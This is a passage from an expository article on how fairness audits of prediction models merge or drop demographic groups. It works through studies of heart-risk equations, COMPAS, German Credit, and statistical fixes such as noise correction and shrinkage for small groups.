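Some researchers have finer labels but merge them. *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models* describes a fairness check on a model that finds mentions of drug use in medical notes. The researchers merged labels such as "Hispanic/Latino – Puerto Rican" into four broad groups before comparing results. They also required each group to include at least five patients who used a given substance, a minimum that many finer groups might not have met. But in the Boston data, a record of drug abuse was about four times as common among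 Puerto Rican patients as among other Hispanic patients, so a drug-use detector's performance is worth checking separately for these two groups.

### A heart-risk score in California

Two recent studies test the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations on Asian subgroups. The equations estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next 10 or 30 years without using race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, compared the 10-year predictions with the medical records of 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California.

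They sorted patients into ten bands by predicted risk and fitted a line to the observed risk in each band. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the equations overestimate risk, and a slope above 1 means they underestimate it.

| Group | Patients | Calibration slope (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **All Asian** | 81,424 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Asian Indian | 25,182 | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) |
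| Chinese | 24,313 | 0.73 (0.67–0.80) |
| Filipino | 11,539 | 0.77 (0.72–0.82) |
| Japanese | 4,174 | 0.85 (0.76–0.94) |
| Korean | 2,369 | 0.79 (0.64–0.93) |
| Vietnamese | 2,369 | 0.86 (0.78–0.95) |
| Other Asian | 11,478 | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |
| **All Hispanic** | 40,897 | 1.02 (0.94–1.10) |
| Mexican | 19,528 | 1.01 (0.92–1.10) |
| Puerto Rican | 861 | 0.95 (0.54–1.36) |
| Other Hispanic | 20,508 | 1.04 (0.95–1.13) |

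The equations were about right for Asian Indian patients and overestimated risk considerably for Chinese patients, but the average for the whole Asian category shows only a moderate overestimate. A doctor who reduced every Asian patient's estimate by 16% would make the predictions worse for Asian Indian patients and still leave them too high for Chinese patients.

The Hispanic category looks much more even, but the evidence is weak. Half of these patients are in "other Hispanic", which is itself a merged group, and the interval for Puerto Rican patients is too wide to rule out a large error in either direction.

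The broad groups differed more than the groups inside them, unlike in Boston, so Boston's result is not a general rule. The slopes for Asian, Hispanic, black and white patients range from 0.84 to 1.18, a span of 0.34. The seven Asian subgroups span 0.26 and the three Hispanic ones only 0.09. An auditor who split only the Asian category would therefore have found most of the variation that the broad categories hide in this study.

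Yan and colleagues conclude that the equations predict accurately across Asian and Hispanic populations. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, a review of the 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure, cites a validation in more than 361,000 patients as evidence of robust calibration across racial and ethnic groups. The description of calibration as robust fits the Asian Indian and Mexican patients better than the Chinese patients.

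Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, tested the equations on 542,848 adults in Southern California. The equations again performed well for Asian adults overall but unevenly across seven Asian groups. After adjustment for age and sex, Chinese adults had 2.6 cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years, compared with 4.1 among Filipino adults.

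Researchers often merge Asian people with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. In this study, Pacific Islanders had the highest rate of any group, 6.0, compared with 5.2 for white adults and 3.7 for Asian adults. Because there were 110,855 Asian adults and only 7,716 Pacific Islanders, a merged group would have a rate of about 3.9, well below the rate for white adults.

About a quarter of the Asian adults (24.3%) gave no finer group, and they do not seem to be a random selection. Weighted by size, the seven named groups average about 3.4 events per 1,000 person-years. The average for all Asian adults is 3.7, so the rate among those with no finer label must be about 4.7, higher than in any named group. An audit that dropped them would leave out people at unusually high risk.

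Results for a narrowly defined group may not carry over to another country either. In Northern California, the equations overestimated Chinese patients' risk of atherosclerotic disease, which includes heart attacks and most strokes. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* found that the equations underestimated this risk for men in China but were accurate for women there. "Chinese" is a narrower label than "Asian", but it still covers people whose health depends on where they live and their sex.

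### Asian students in physics courses

Large differences within the Asian category also appear in education. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) divided Asian students in introductory physics courses into 19 subgroups. After the course, the average test scores of the highest and lowest subgroups were 15.4 percentage points apart, about the same gap as before the course. For 15 of the 19, the probability that the subgroup's average differed from the overall Asian average was above 95%.

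The study measured students' results, not an algorithm's accuracy, but differences in outcomes were the best available explanation for the uneven error rates in Boston. If a college used one cut-off to predict who would fail physics, it could miss a larger share of the failing students in higher-scoring subgroups and wrongly flag more students in lower-scoring ones.

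## How common is two-group coding, and who is lost in it?

The COMPAS file lists six racial categories: African-American, Caucasian, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other. Most fairness papers that use it compare only two. Simson and colleagues, who ran the Bank Marketing experiment, also recorded how published papers prepare popular datasets. They found 69 publications from 2014 to mid-2021 that used COMPAS, and 59 of these gave enough detail to determine how they handled race.

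| Treatment of race | Publications |
|---|---|
| Dropped some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six groups | 1 |

Of the 59 publications, 53 ended up with two groups. Five others dropped or merged some groups but kept at least three. Asian and Native American people remained separate groups only in the one publication that kept every group.

These figures describe academic papers, since Simson and colleagues did not interview people who test systems in companies. The figures may also be out of date. When the researchers checked papers from two major 2023 conferences, most of the popular datasets were still popular, but COMPAS had fallen from 24.6% to 12.5% of dataset uses. Folktables, a newer collection of census data that includes ACSPublicCoverage, had risen to second place. The researchers did not check how the 2023 papers grouped race, so the proportion of papers that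 use two groups may have changed too.

### Dropping and merging

The two ways of reducing six groups to two have different effects. The fairness toolkit Responsibly loads 6,172 COMPAS records: 3,175 African-American, 2,103 Caucasian, 509 Hispanic, 343 other, 31 Asian and 11 Native American. The table shows three two-group versions of these records.

| Coding | First group | Second group | The 509 Hispanic defendants |
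|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the two largest groups | African-American (3,175) | Caucasian (2,103) | Left out |
| White against everyone else | Caucasian (2,103) | Not Caucasian (4,069) | Grouped with black defendants |
| Black against everyone else | African-American (3,175) | Other (2,997) | Grouped with white defendants |

The first coding, the most common in the 59 publications, leaves out 894 people, about one in seven. If COMPAS flagged every Hispanic defendant as high-risk, the rates for the two remaining groups would stay the same.

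Merging keeps these people in the measurement but dilutes their results. Hispanic defendants make up 12.5% of the "not Caucasian" group. If the tool flagged all of them instead of 30%, the group's positive rate would rise by almost 9 percentage points. An auditor would probably notice the rise but could easily attribute it to black defendants, who make up 78% of the group. Flagging all 11 Native American defendants instead of none would raise the rate by less than 0.3 points.

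Simson and colleagues criticize both dropping groups and merging them as exclusionary. But dropping groups at least leaves an accurate rate for each group that remains, and the results of an audit that openly covers only black and white defendants aren't presented as applying to anyone else, whereas a merged rate appears to cover everybody. Dropping groups does more harm when researchers do it before training, because the model then learns nothing from the people they removed, even though a court could still use it on them.

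### Racial categories in other fairness papers

COMPAS papers may use two groups more often than fairness research in general. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that discuss race. All appeared between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Only 24 of them used specific racial categories:

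| Categories | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 11 |
| White and non-white | 3 |
| Black and non-black | 2 |
| More than two racial groups | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 24 because some papers used several sets of categories. At most 16 of the 24 papers, or two thirds, used two racial groups, compared with 90% in the COMPAS count.

The eight papers with more than two groups used nine different sets of categories. All nine sets included black and white people, seven included Hispanic people and five included Asian people. None of the 24 papers used exactly the US census categories.

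The choice of categories sometimes varied within a paper. One paper reported results for seven categories, then for five, then for two. The five-category list omitted the Asian and Hispanic categories, and Abdu and colleagues could not tell whether the paper had dropped these people or moved them into "other".

People with more than one racial identity are especially hard to trace. Only three of the 24 papers explained how they classified these people. One put them in a "mixed" category, another counted them as "other", and the third left them out. In a comparison of black and white people, a researcher could put someone with one black and one white parent in the black group, in both groups or in neither. If the paper doesn't report this choice, readers can't check whether it affected the result.

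Two-group coding can also hide people inside the group that auditors treat as advantaged. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that US categories count people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as white, although many do not see themselves as white and their experiences differ from those of people of European descent. If a system treats them badly, the rate of favorable outcomes for white people falls slightly and the gap between white and non-white people shrinks, so the system looks fairer. A single "Hispanic" category can similarly hide discrimination that black Hispanic people face for being black.

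### The "other" category

Researchers who keep only a few large groups often put everyone else in a category called "other". The people in it may have nothing in common except that their groups were small, and who is included depends on which groups the researchers named. In the COMPAS papers that compare "African-American" with "other", about 70% of the "other" group is white.

In one medical study, this was the only group for which the models failed a fairness test. In *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024) trained four models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of surgery. Of the 112,077 patients, 67.2% were white, 9.2% were black, 5.6% were "other", and 18% had no recorded race.

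The four-fifths rule compares the rate of favourable predictions in two groups and flags a ratio outside about 0.8 to 1.25. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the models passed this test for black patients compared with white patients and failed it only for "other" patients.

The researchers might have missed this failure if they had merged black and "other" patients. Black patients would make up 62% of the merged group and "other" patients 38%. If the ratio for black patients were 1, the merged ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the ratio for "other" patients were below about 0.47 (0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.47 ≈ 0.8). The researchers would also have missed the failure if they had compared only black and white patients.

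The failure is hard to interpret, however, because the study's only named groups were white and black patients, and anyone recorded as Asian, Native American or Pacific Islander was counted as "other". The models could have worked well for one of these groups and badly for another. Ahmed adds that the category may include patients whose race the hospital recorded incorrectly, or who had not stated it themselves.

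"Other" patients also had the lowest false positive rate in every model, and a higher false negative rate than black patients in three of the four. Both results tend to occur when a model flags fewer people in a group. As with the Brazilian patients in Boston, this could mean that the models underestimated these patients' risk or that fewer of them returned to hospital. Ahmed treats the result as a sign of possible unfairness, which seems right, because it gives the hospital a reason to look at the groups inside "other" but doesn't identify a group whose predictions need correcting.

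The patients with no recorded race outnumber the black and "other" patients combined. If patients from some groups were less likely to have their race recorded, the results for those groups may not represent them well.

### White and non-white patients in clinical studies

Recent clinical research still uses two-group coding. In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) evaluated a model for predicting depression after childbirth that a health system planned to use. The model takes race as an input, and the researchers sorted race into five groups: white, Asian, black, other and unknown. For the fairness evaluation, they compared only white and non-white patients. They define a protected attribute as "a binary grouping variable", so their definition of fairness allows only two groups.

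Liu and colleagues justify comparing non-white patients with white ones by citing evidence that women of colour face greater barriers to treatment for postpartum depression than white women. This is a good reason for the comparison, but it doesn't show that the model treats all non-white patients alike. If it flagged too many black patients and too few Asian patients, the two errors could cancel out. The researchers also put every patient without the "privileged value" in the unprivileged group. Taken literally, this rule counts a patient as non-white if she declined to state her race.

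The total number of patients doesn't explain the merger. One of the three datasets covers 8,007 patients from 2019, of whom 3,557 were white. The other 4,450 were a majority, and some of the groups among them were probably large enough to examine separately.

The "other" category also differed between the study's data sources. In the research network's data, it included people of multiple races as well as Native American and Pacific Islander patients. The hospital's list has no entry for multiple races, although it includes "other combinations not described". A result for "other" patients may therefore describe different kinds of people in each source.

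A study of Parkinson's disease had a better reason for merging groups, because some of them were very small. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases* (Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues, 2025) trained models to detect the disease from how people trace lines with a mouse and press keys on a computer. Of the 251 participants, 185 were white. The researchers merged the 39 black, 20 Native American, 4 Pacific Islander and 2 Asian participants into a "non-white" group.

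Two Asian participants are too few to evaluate the models for Asian people, however they are coded. Merging them with 63 others doesn't solve this. The merged "non-white" group is 60% Black and 3% Asian, so its results provide almost no evidence about Asian people.

The merged group was also very uneven. Of the 39 black participants, 33 had or suspected they had Parkinson's disease, compared with 51 of the 185 white participants. At most 18 people without the disease were not white. To balance the data, Tumpa and colleagues resampled this small group, which repeats the same people's data but adds no new information. They report no statistically significant effect of ethnicity on the predictions, but acknowledge that the results varied too much to draw a conclusion. A reader who sees only the first statement could wrongly take it as evidence of fairness.

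### Sex and gender

Two-group coding of sex can be wrong as well as too coarse. German Credit, a popular dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s, has a column that combines sex with marital status. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so the column can't be used to tell the sex of borrowers with that code. Yet Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset reported extracting sex or gender from it.

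AIF360, IBM's widely used fairness toolkit, makes the same mistake when it offers sex as a protected attribute for German Credit. Its source code, reproduced in Snyk's *How to use the aif360.datasets.StandardDataset function in aif360*, assigns one sex to each status code and labels the shared code "female". The "women" in the resulting data therefore include single men. If a model treats single people differently from married people, an auditor could mistake part of that difference for bias against women, or miss a real bias.

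Other datasets do record sex, but usually only as male or female. The default codings in AIF360's *Base Class* documentation use these two values for COMPAS, German Credit and Adult, a dataset of census records used to predict income. Such data cannot show how a model treats non-binary people, or whether it treats transgender people differently from others of the same recorded sex. Adding categories to the audit would not help, because the file doesn't contain the information.

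### Disability and age

Disability is even harder to study, because few datasets include it. Simson and colleagues found information on disability or health in three of 36 datasets, and none of the experiments they reviewed used it as a protected attribute. When they checked papers from 2023, they found only isolated experiments on disability. None of the 36 datasets included religion.

Adding a single yes-or-no column for disability would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an employer's program scores recorded speech and accepts 10% of applicants with a speech impairment and 50% of everyone else. If one in ten disabled applicants has a speech impairment, the acceptance rate for all disabled applicants is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%. The gap between disabled and other applicants is only 4 points, although the program rejects 90% of applicants with a speech impairment. An audit of this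 program needs to record speech impairment separately. Simson and colleagues suggest that the variety of disabilities, and researchers' concern about oversimplifying them, may have led the field to study other attributes.

AIF360 codes age as two groups too. By default, it treats German Credit borrowers aged 25 or older as privileged and younger borrowers as unprivileged, a division that Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2009. It uses the same cut-off for the Bank Marketing data. A 75-year-old therefore counts as privileged, and any discrimination against older customers would reduce the measured bias against younger ones.

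### Why do researchers use two groups?

Researchers rarely explain their choice of racial categories. Only 13 of the 60 papers that Abdu and colleagues examined gave any reason for it, and even among the 24 with specific categories, only nine did. Studies of published papers can therefore suggest causes of two-group coding but cannot measure how much each one matters. Simson and colleagues suggest that binary coding makes it easier to develop and compare methods, but they describe this explanation as speculation.

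Some methods required two groups. Abdu and colleagues quote a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, which set the privileged group to 1 and everyone else to 0 because some of the algorithms could not handle more than two groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that many methods for group fairness still assume one privileged and one underprivileged group. But nine of the ten methods in Defrance and colleagues' benchmark accept more than two. This limit may explain why many older COMPAS papers used two groups, but it is a weaker reason for new papers to do so. It is weaker still for an audit that only measures bias, since computing a rate for each of six groups requires no special method.

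Software can carry two-group coding over from earlier work. AIF360's standard class for loading data is, according to its documentation, loosely based on the code from Friedler and colleagues' comparison. The class maps every protected attribute to 1 for privileged and 0 for unprivileged. Researchers who use it to load COMPAS get "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian" by default, and the toolkit's introductory tutorial on credit also codes age as 1 or 0. In contrast, an example in Fairlearn's guide uses three groups, labelled a, b and c, and users can also supply several sensitive attributes at once.

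The contrast shows that a fairness toolkit does not have to be limited to two groups. AIF360 has a newer function for loading COMPAS that leaves race as it is unless the user asks for two groups. It then keeps "Caucasian" and "African-American" instead of dividing people into "Caucasian" and "Not Caucasian". *COMPAS Dataset* in mlr3fairness, a toolkit for the R programming language, includes a ready-made task with the same two groups.

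However, toolkit defaults probably do not explain most of the COMPAS count, because AIF360's older default merges the smaller groups, whereas most of the publications dropped them. Many researchers must have followed another example or made the choice themselves.

Small samples are a concern, especially for the 11 Native American defendants in COMPAS. In one paper that Abdu and colleagues quote, researchers merged rare categories to make their statistical comparisons more robust. But this concern hardly applies to the 509 Hispanic defendants. If COMPAS flagged 40% of them, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, small enough for a researcher to detect a large gap. Researchers could report this group separately and leave out only the smallest groups.

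Privacy is a better explanation for missing attributes than for merged groups. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about religion and health, and US law limits what employers may ask about disability. These rules make such data harder to collect. Merging can protect people in very small groups from being identified. But the COMPAS file already lists race in six categories, so a researcher who reports a rate for Hispanic defendants reveals no new personal information.

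Researchers also inherit categories from whoever collected the data. One paper in Abdu and colleagues' sample treated race and ethnicity as a single attribute because the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office had recorded them that way. Inherited categories can prevent researchers from coding groups more finely, but they cannot explain why researchers would reduce six recorded groups to two.

Habit explains more of the pattern. Researchers who propose a new method want to compare it with earlier ones, which is easier with the same datasets and groups. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a benchmark of methods that change the training data, still uses Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. The mistaken use of sex in German Credit is perhaps the clearest evidence of habit, because neither small samples nor the limits of a method could justify studying an attribute that the data do not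 contain.

A shared coding makes results easier to compare, but researchers could keep that advantage by reporting the usual two groups alongside the finer ones. Studies also don't all need the same categories. Abdu (2023), summarizing the research for a general audience, points out that different categories can be appropriate in different social settings. The differences among the COMPAS papers are harder to defend this way, because the papers prepare the race column in eight different ways even though they all use data from the same Florida county.

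## What goes wrong when the groups become small?

The COMPAS file includes only 11 Native American defendants, too few to measure an error rate reliably. This unreliability in small groups is the best argument for coarse coding. The more groups an auditor compares, the fewer people each group contains, and the further its measured error rate tends to be from its true rate. A score based on the most extreme group will then often depend on a group whose rate is extreme only by chance.

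### A large gap without any bias

Suppose a bank tosses a fair coin for each of 5,000 applicants, so everyone has a 50% chance of approval. An auditor who divides the applicants into K groups of equal size will still find a gap between the highest and lowest approval rates. Its expected size takes three steps to calculate:

1. Each group has n = 5,000 / K people, so the standard error of its rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n) = 0.5 / √n.
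2. The group rates behave roughly like K independent draws from a normal distribution. The expected distance between the highest and lowest draw is 1.13 standard errors for 2 draws, 3.08 for 10 and 4.50 for 50.
3. The expected max-min gap is the standard error multiplied by this distance.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected range, in standard errors | Expected max-min gap | Expected fairness violation |
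|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.010 | 1.13 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.022 | 3.08 | 0.069 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.050 | 4.50 | 0.225 | 0.25 |

With 50 groups, the highest approval rate would typically be about 61% and the lowest about 39% by chance alone. Most readers would mistake this gap for serious discrimination.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement*, by Lum, Zhang and Bower, simulates the same situation with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups, including cases where the true rates differ. All six scores tested overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. An auditor who compared 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model was more biased by language than by age when the true disparities were the same.

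Real groups are rarely equal in size, and some are much smaller than average. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) drew samples of 5,000 from the records of US diabetes patients and divided them by race, sex and age into 32 groups. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 people, whereas an equal division would have put about 156 in each. Only six patients were Hispanic women over 80.

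True positive rates are even noisier, because they use only the truly positive cases. If one applicant in ten is truly positive, a group of 100 has ten such cases. The standard error of a 50% rate is then 16 points, compared with 5 for a rate calculated over the whole group.

### How much of the increase is noise?

A finer coding raises the measured gap even at the coin-tossing bank, because the proof that merging groups cannot increase the gap applies to any set of rates, including rates that differ only by chance. So when a finer coding raises the measured bias, the increase includes noise, though part of it may be real.

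To estimate the noise, an auditor can shuffle the group labels among the applicants and recompute the score. Shuffling keeps the group sizes the same but removes any connection between group and decision. After a thousand shuffles, the auditor knows what score to expect if there is no bias. The auditor has to repeat this for each coding, because the group sizes differ.

Subtracting the baseline from the measured gap, however, would underestimate the true gap. Suppose the true approval rates of 50 groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 people per group, chance adds errors whose standard deviation is also 5 points. The variances add, so the measured rates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points and an expected gap of 4.5 × 7.1 = 32 points. The true gap and the gap that chance alone would produce are each about 22.5 points, so subtraction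 would leave about 9 points, less than half the true gap.

Noise probably explains little of the tenfold increase in Defrance and colleagues' large benchmark. If the overall positive rate were 30%, chance would rarely move a group's rate by 48% of that, or about 14 percentage points, unless the group had fewer than about 100 people. Noise is a bigger concern in Simson and colleagues' evaluations, which include much smaller groups. Movva and colleagues checked for noise by shrinking their broad groups.

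### A real gap that tests miss

Noise can also hide real bias. Suppose the bank approves 50% of applicants overall but only 40% of one group, and the auditor has data on 40 members of that group. On average the bank approves 16 of them, compared with 20 if it had no bias. But an unbiased bank would also approve 16 or fewer about 13% of the time by chance.

The result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the bank approves 13 or fewer of the 40. If the true approval rate is 40%, this happens in about 21% of samples (the test's *power*), so the auditor will miss the bias about four times out of five. An auditor who tests 50 groups needs stronger evidence from each. With the Bonferroni correction that Movva and colleagues used, the bank would have to approve 9 or fewer. The power is then below 2%, so the auditor will almost never find the bias. For a single test to have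 a power of 80%, the auditor would need about 200 people from the group, or about 800 if the gap were 5 points instead of 10.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate the smallest group in which any result could count as evidence of bias. If a system refuses half of all people, nine refusals in a group of ten are enough to show a disadvantage. If it refuses 90%, even refusing every member is evidence only when the group has at least 35 members, because without bias, 35 refusals in a row have a probability of 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. This is a serious limit for audits of hiring or university admissions, where most applicants are rejected.

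Ferrara and colleagues replace the usual fixed threshold, such as a 10-point gap, with a test that accounts for group size. For one small group in the COMPAS data, a 10-point threshold indicated bias in roughly half of 20 random splits of the data, while their test found no significant difference in any of them. For a large group in the Adult census data, the threshold missed a statistically significant gap.

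They use a standard normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones, where the approximation can fail badly. One of their groups contained only two people, girls under 18 whose race the census recorded as "other". The model predicted a low income for both, so their positive rate was 0%, about 20 points below everyone else's. The standard formula gave a 95% confidence interval from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is very narrow for a sample of two, because it estimates uncertainty from the variation within the group and the two predictions were identical. Bootstrapping gave the same interval because it resamples the same two people. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points, which correctly reflects how little can be inferred from two people.

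### Who has to prove what?

An auditor still has to decide what to conclude about a group that is too small to test. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* compares two answers. An optimist considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist considers it unfair until the data show that it works well enough for every group. Both use the interval

m ± 1.64 √(m(1 − m) / n)

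where m is the model's accuracy for a group of n people. If the accuracy is 70% in a group of 40, the interval runs from 58% to 82%. Suppose the required accuracy is 75%. The optimist passes the model because its true accuracy could be higher than that, while the pessimist fails it because the true accuracy could be lower. With 1,000 people, the interval runs from 68% to 72%, and both fail it.

The optimist's rule gives a company a reason not to collect more data about a group for which its model may work badly. The pessimist's rule removes that incentive, but it fails every model that serves a very small group, however good the model is. Neither verdict is a measurement, so an audit should also be able to conclude that there is too little data to tell. Herlihy and colleagues reach this conclusion about false negative rates among their diabetes patients. They found no significant differences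 between groups, but because the intervals were so wide, they attribute this to small samples rather than equal performance.

The size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues gives very small groups no protection. If the auditor tolerates a weighted deviation of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed that limit, even if the model is wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else.

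### Subtracting the noise from the variance

Lum, Zhang and Bower propose measuring bias by the variance of the group rates, because the effect of noise on the variance has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the groups. The auditor can therefore subtract an estimate of the second part:

corrected variance = variance of the group rates − average of Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ

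where Yₖ is the measured rate of group k and nₖ its number of people. If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero. At the coin-tossing bank with 50 groups, the measured variance is about 0.0025, the correction is about 0.0025, and the result is close to zero.

The correction works for a single estimate but not for a confidence interval from bootstrapping. Resampling the people in each group adds a second round of random error to the one already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract nearly twice as much. Lum and colleagues call this the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on 5,000 simulated people in 100 groups and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance:

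| True rates | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| All 80% | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| From 10% to 90% | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| From 10% to 90% | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated a clear disparity by both race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the true positive rates may have been equal across the groups.

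Very small groups are still a problem. A group of one has a rate of either 0% or 100%, so Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) is zero and the formula subtracts nothing, even though groups of this size are the noisiest. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain only one person.

The variance is also a poor way to find one badly treated group among many. Suppose the bank approves 30% of one group of 100 and 50% of each of the other 49 groups. The true variance is only 0.0008, about one and a half times the standard error of the corrected estimate, so the auditor could easily mistake it for noise. Yet the group's approval rate is four standard errors below that of the others, which is strong evidence of a difference even after a correction for 50 tests. The corrected variance is useful for comparing codings or models, but an audit meant to find the worst-treated group should also test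 each group separately.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Another remedy is to improve each group's estimate by using data about the other groups. Statisticians call this *smoothing* or *shrinkage* because it moves extreme rates towards typical ones.

The simplest version adds imaginary people to each group. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, give the formula

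smoothed rate = (approvals + α) / (people + 2α)

With α = 1, the auditor adds one approval and one refusal to each group. A group with no approvals among four people then has a rate of 1/6, or 17%, instead of 0%. Without this addition, the rate of zero would make differential fairness infinite, because that score is based on the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates.

Foulds and colleagues also propose a *hierarchical* logistic regression. It first predicts each group's rate from its separate attributes, so data about women and about black people both contribute to the estimate for black women. It then lets each group deviate from this prediction, and the deviation can be larger if the group has more data. To test the methods, the researchers estimated differential fairness from 1% of a dataset and compared the result with estimates from all of it. The table shows the average error:

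| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Unsmoothed rates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Imaginary people | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Bayesian naive Bayes | 1.61 | 2.08 |
| Bayesian neural network | 2.21 | 0.88 |

An error of 2.11 on this logarithmic scale means that the estimated ratio between two groups is wrong by a factor of about eight. Hierarchical regression reduces this to a factor of 1.4. But naive Bayes did worse than no smoothing on COMPAS, and the neural network did worse on both datasets. The true value is unknown, so the researchers used the median of all the methods' estimates from the full data instead, which weakens the comparison. They had also merged Native American people into "other" before testing a method designed for small groups, though they note that keeping the groups separate would probably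 have made their methods look better.

Herlihy and colleagues use a different regression. If Zₐ is the measured rate of group a, σₐ its standard error and φₐ a list of the group's characteristics, they choose the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimize

Σₐ (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The first part rewards estimates close to the measured rates, especially for large groups, whose standard errors are small. The second part penalizes large coefficients. The list φₐ includes the group's race, sex and age band, an indicator for the exact combination, and facts about the group such as its average number of hospital visits. With λ = 0, the method returns the measured rates unchanged, and with a very large λ it gives every group the same rate. The researchers choose the value in between that best predicts held-out data.

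The method was tested on samples of 5,000 from 73,988 hospital admissions, with each group's rate in the full pool treated as the truth. Its estimates were much more accurate than the unsmoothed rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two older and simpler shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well. The regression's advantage is that it also provides confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true rate about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about one and a half times as much data, which helps but is not enough to make a group of six informative.

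### When smoothing erases a real disadvantage

The formula for empirical Bayes shows what smoothing assumes:

smoothed rate = μ + (Z − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here Z is the group's measured rate, μ is the average over the groups, σ is the standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true rates. The method treats the true rates as draws from one normal distribution, so it assumes that no group is likely to differ greatly from the rest.

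Suppose the average approval rate is 50%, τ is 5 points, and the bank approves 35% of a group of 40. The standard error is 7.9 points, so the fraction in the formula is 0.29. The smoothed rate is therefore 45.7%, which reduces the gap from 15 points to 4.3. For a group of 1,000 with the same measured rate, the gap would shrink only to 13.6 points. The audit would report a gap about three times as large for the larger group, even though both groups could have suffered the same discrimination.

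The smoothed estimate of 45.7% is better if the small group's low rate was mostly due to chance, but if the low rate was real, smoothing has removed most of the evidence for it. With these numbers, smoothing makes the estimate for a group of 40 more accurate on average if the group's true rate is within about 11 points of the mean, and less accurate otherwise. Tests that average the error over all groups, like those of Herlihy and colleagues, can therefore show a large improvement even if the estimate for the worst-treated group becomes less accurate.

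Herlihy and colleagues' second experiment shows this effect on real data. They applied their method to the error rates of five commercial speech recognition programs. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and smoothing moved both towards the average. The data contained 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. Recordings of one person are similar, so counting each speaker once is the more cautious choice. When the researchers did this, the smoothing became stronger, and the interaction between race and sex went from highly significant to not significant. Auditors should therefore measure a group's size by counting people rather than rows of data.

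Regressions that combine separate attributes also assume that a combined group resembles the groups it belongs to. This assumption fails when the discrimination is intersectional. Suppose a bank approves 20% of black women and 60% of everyone else. If black women are a small group, a regression on sex and race alone predicts an approval rate near 60% for them. The methods of Foulds and colleagues and of Herlihy and colleagues can correct this with a separate term for black women, but both methods keep that term close to zero when the group is small. An auditor who relies on smoothed rates alone is therefore most likely to miss the bias that intersectional coding is supposed to find.

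Newer research has not removed this trade-off. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulates school test results for small groups within US states. A standard hierarchical model pulled the smallest groups towards the common average and gave intervals that were too narrow. The paper's method borrows less when groups seem to differ, which makes its estimates less precise but its intervals more realistic. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts a model that statistical agencies use for small regions, and notes that users of any such method must decide which smoothing model to use and how much to smooth.

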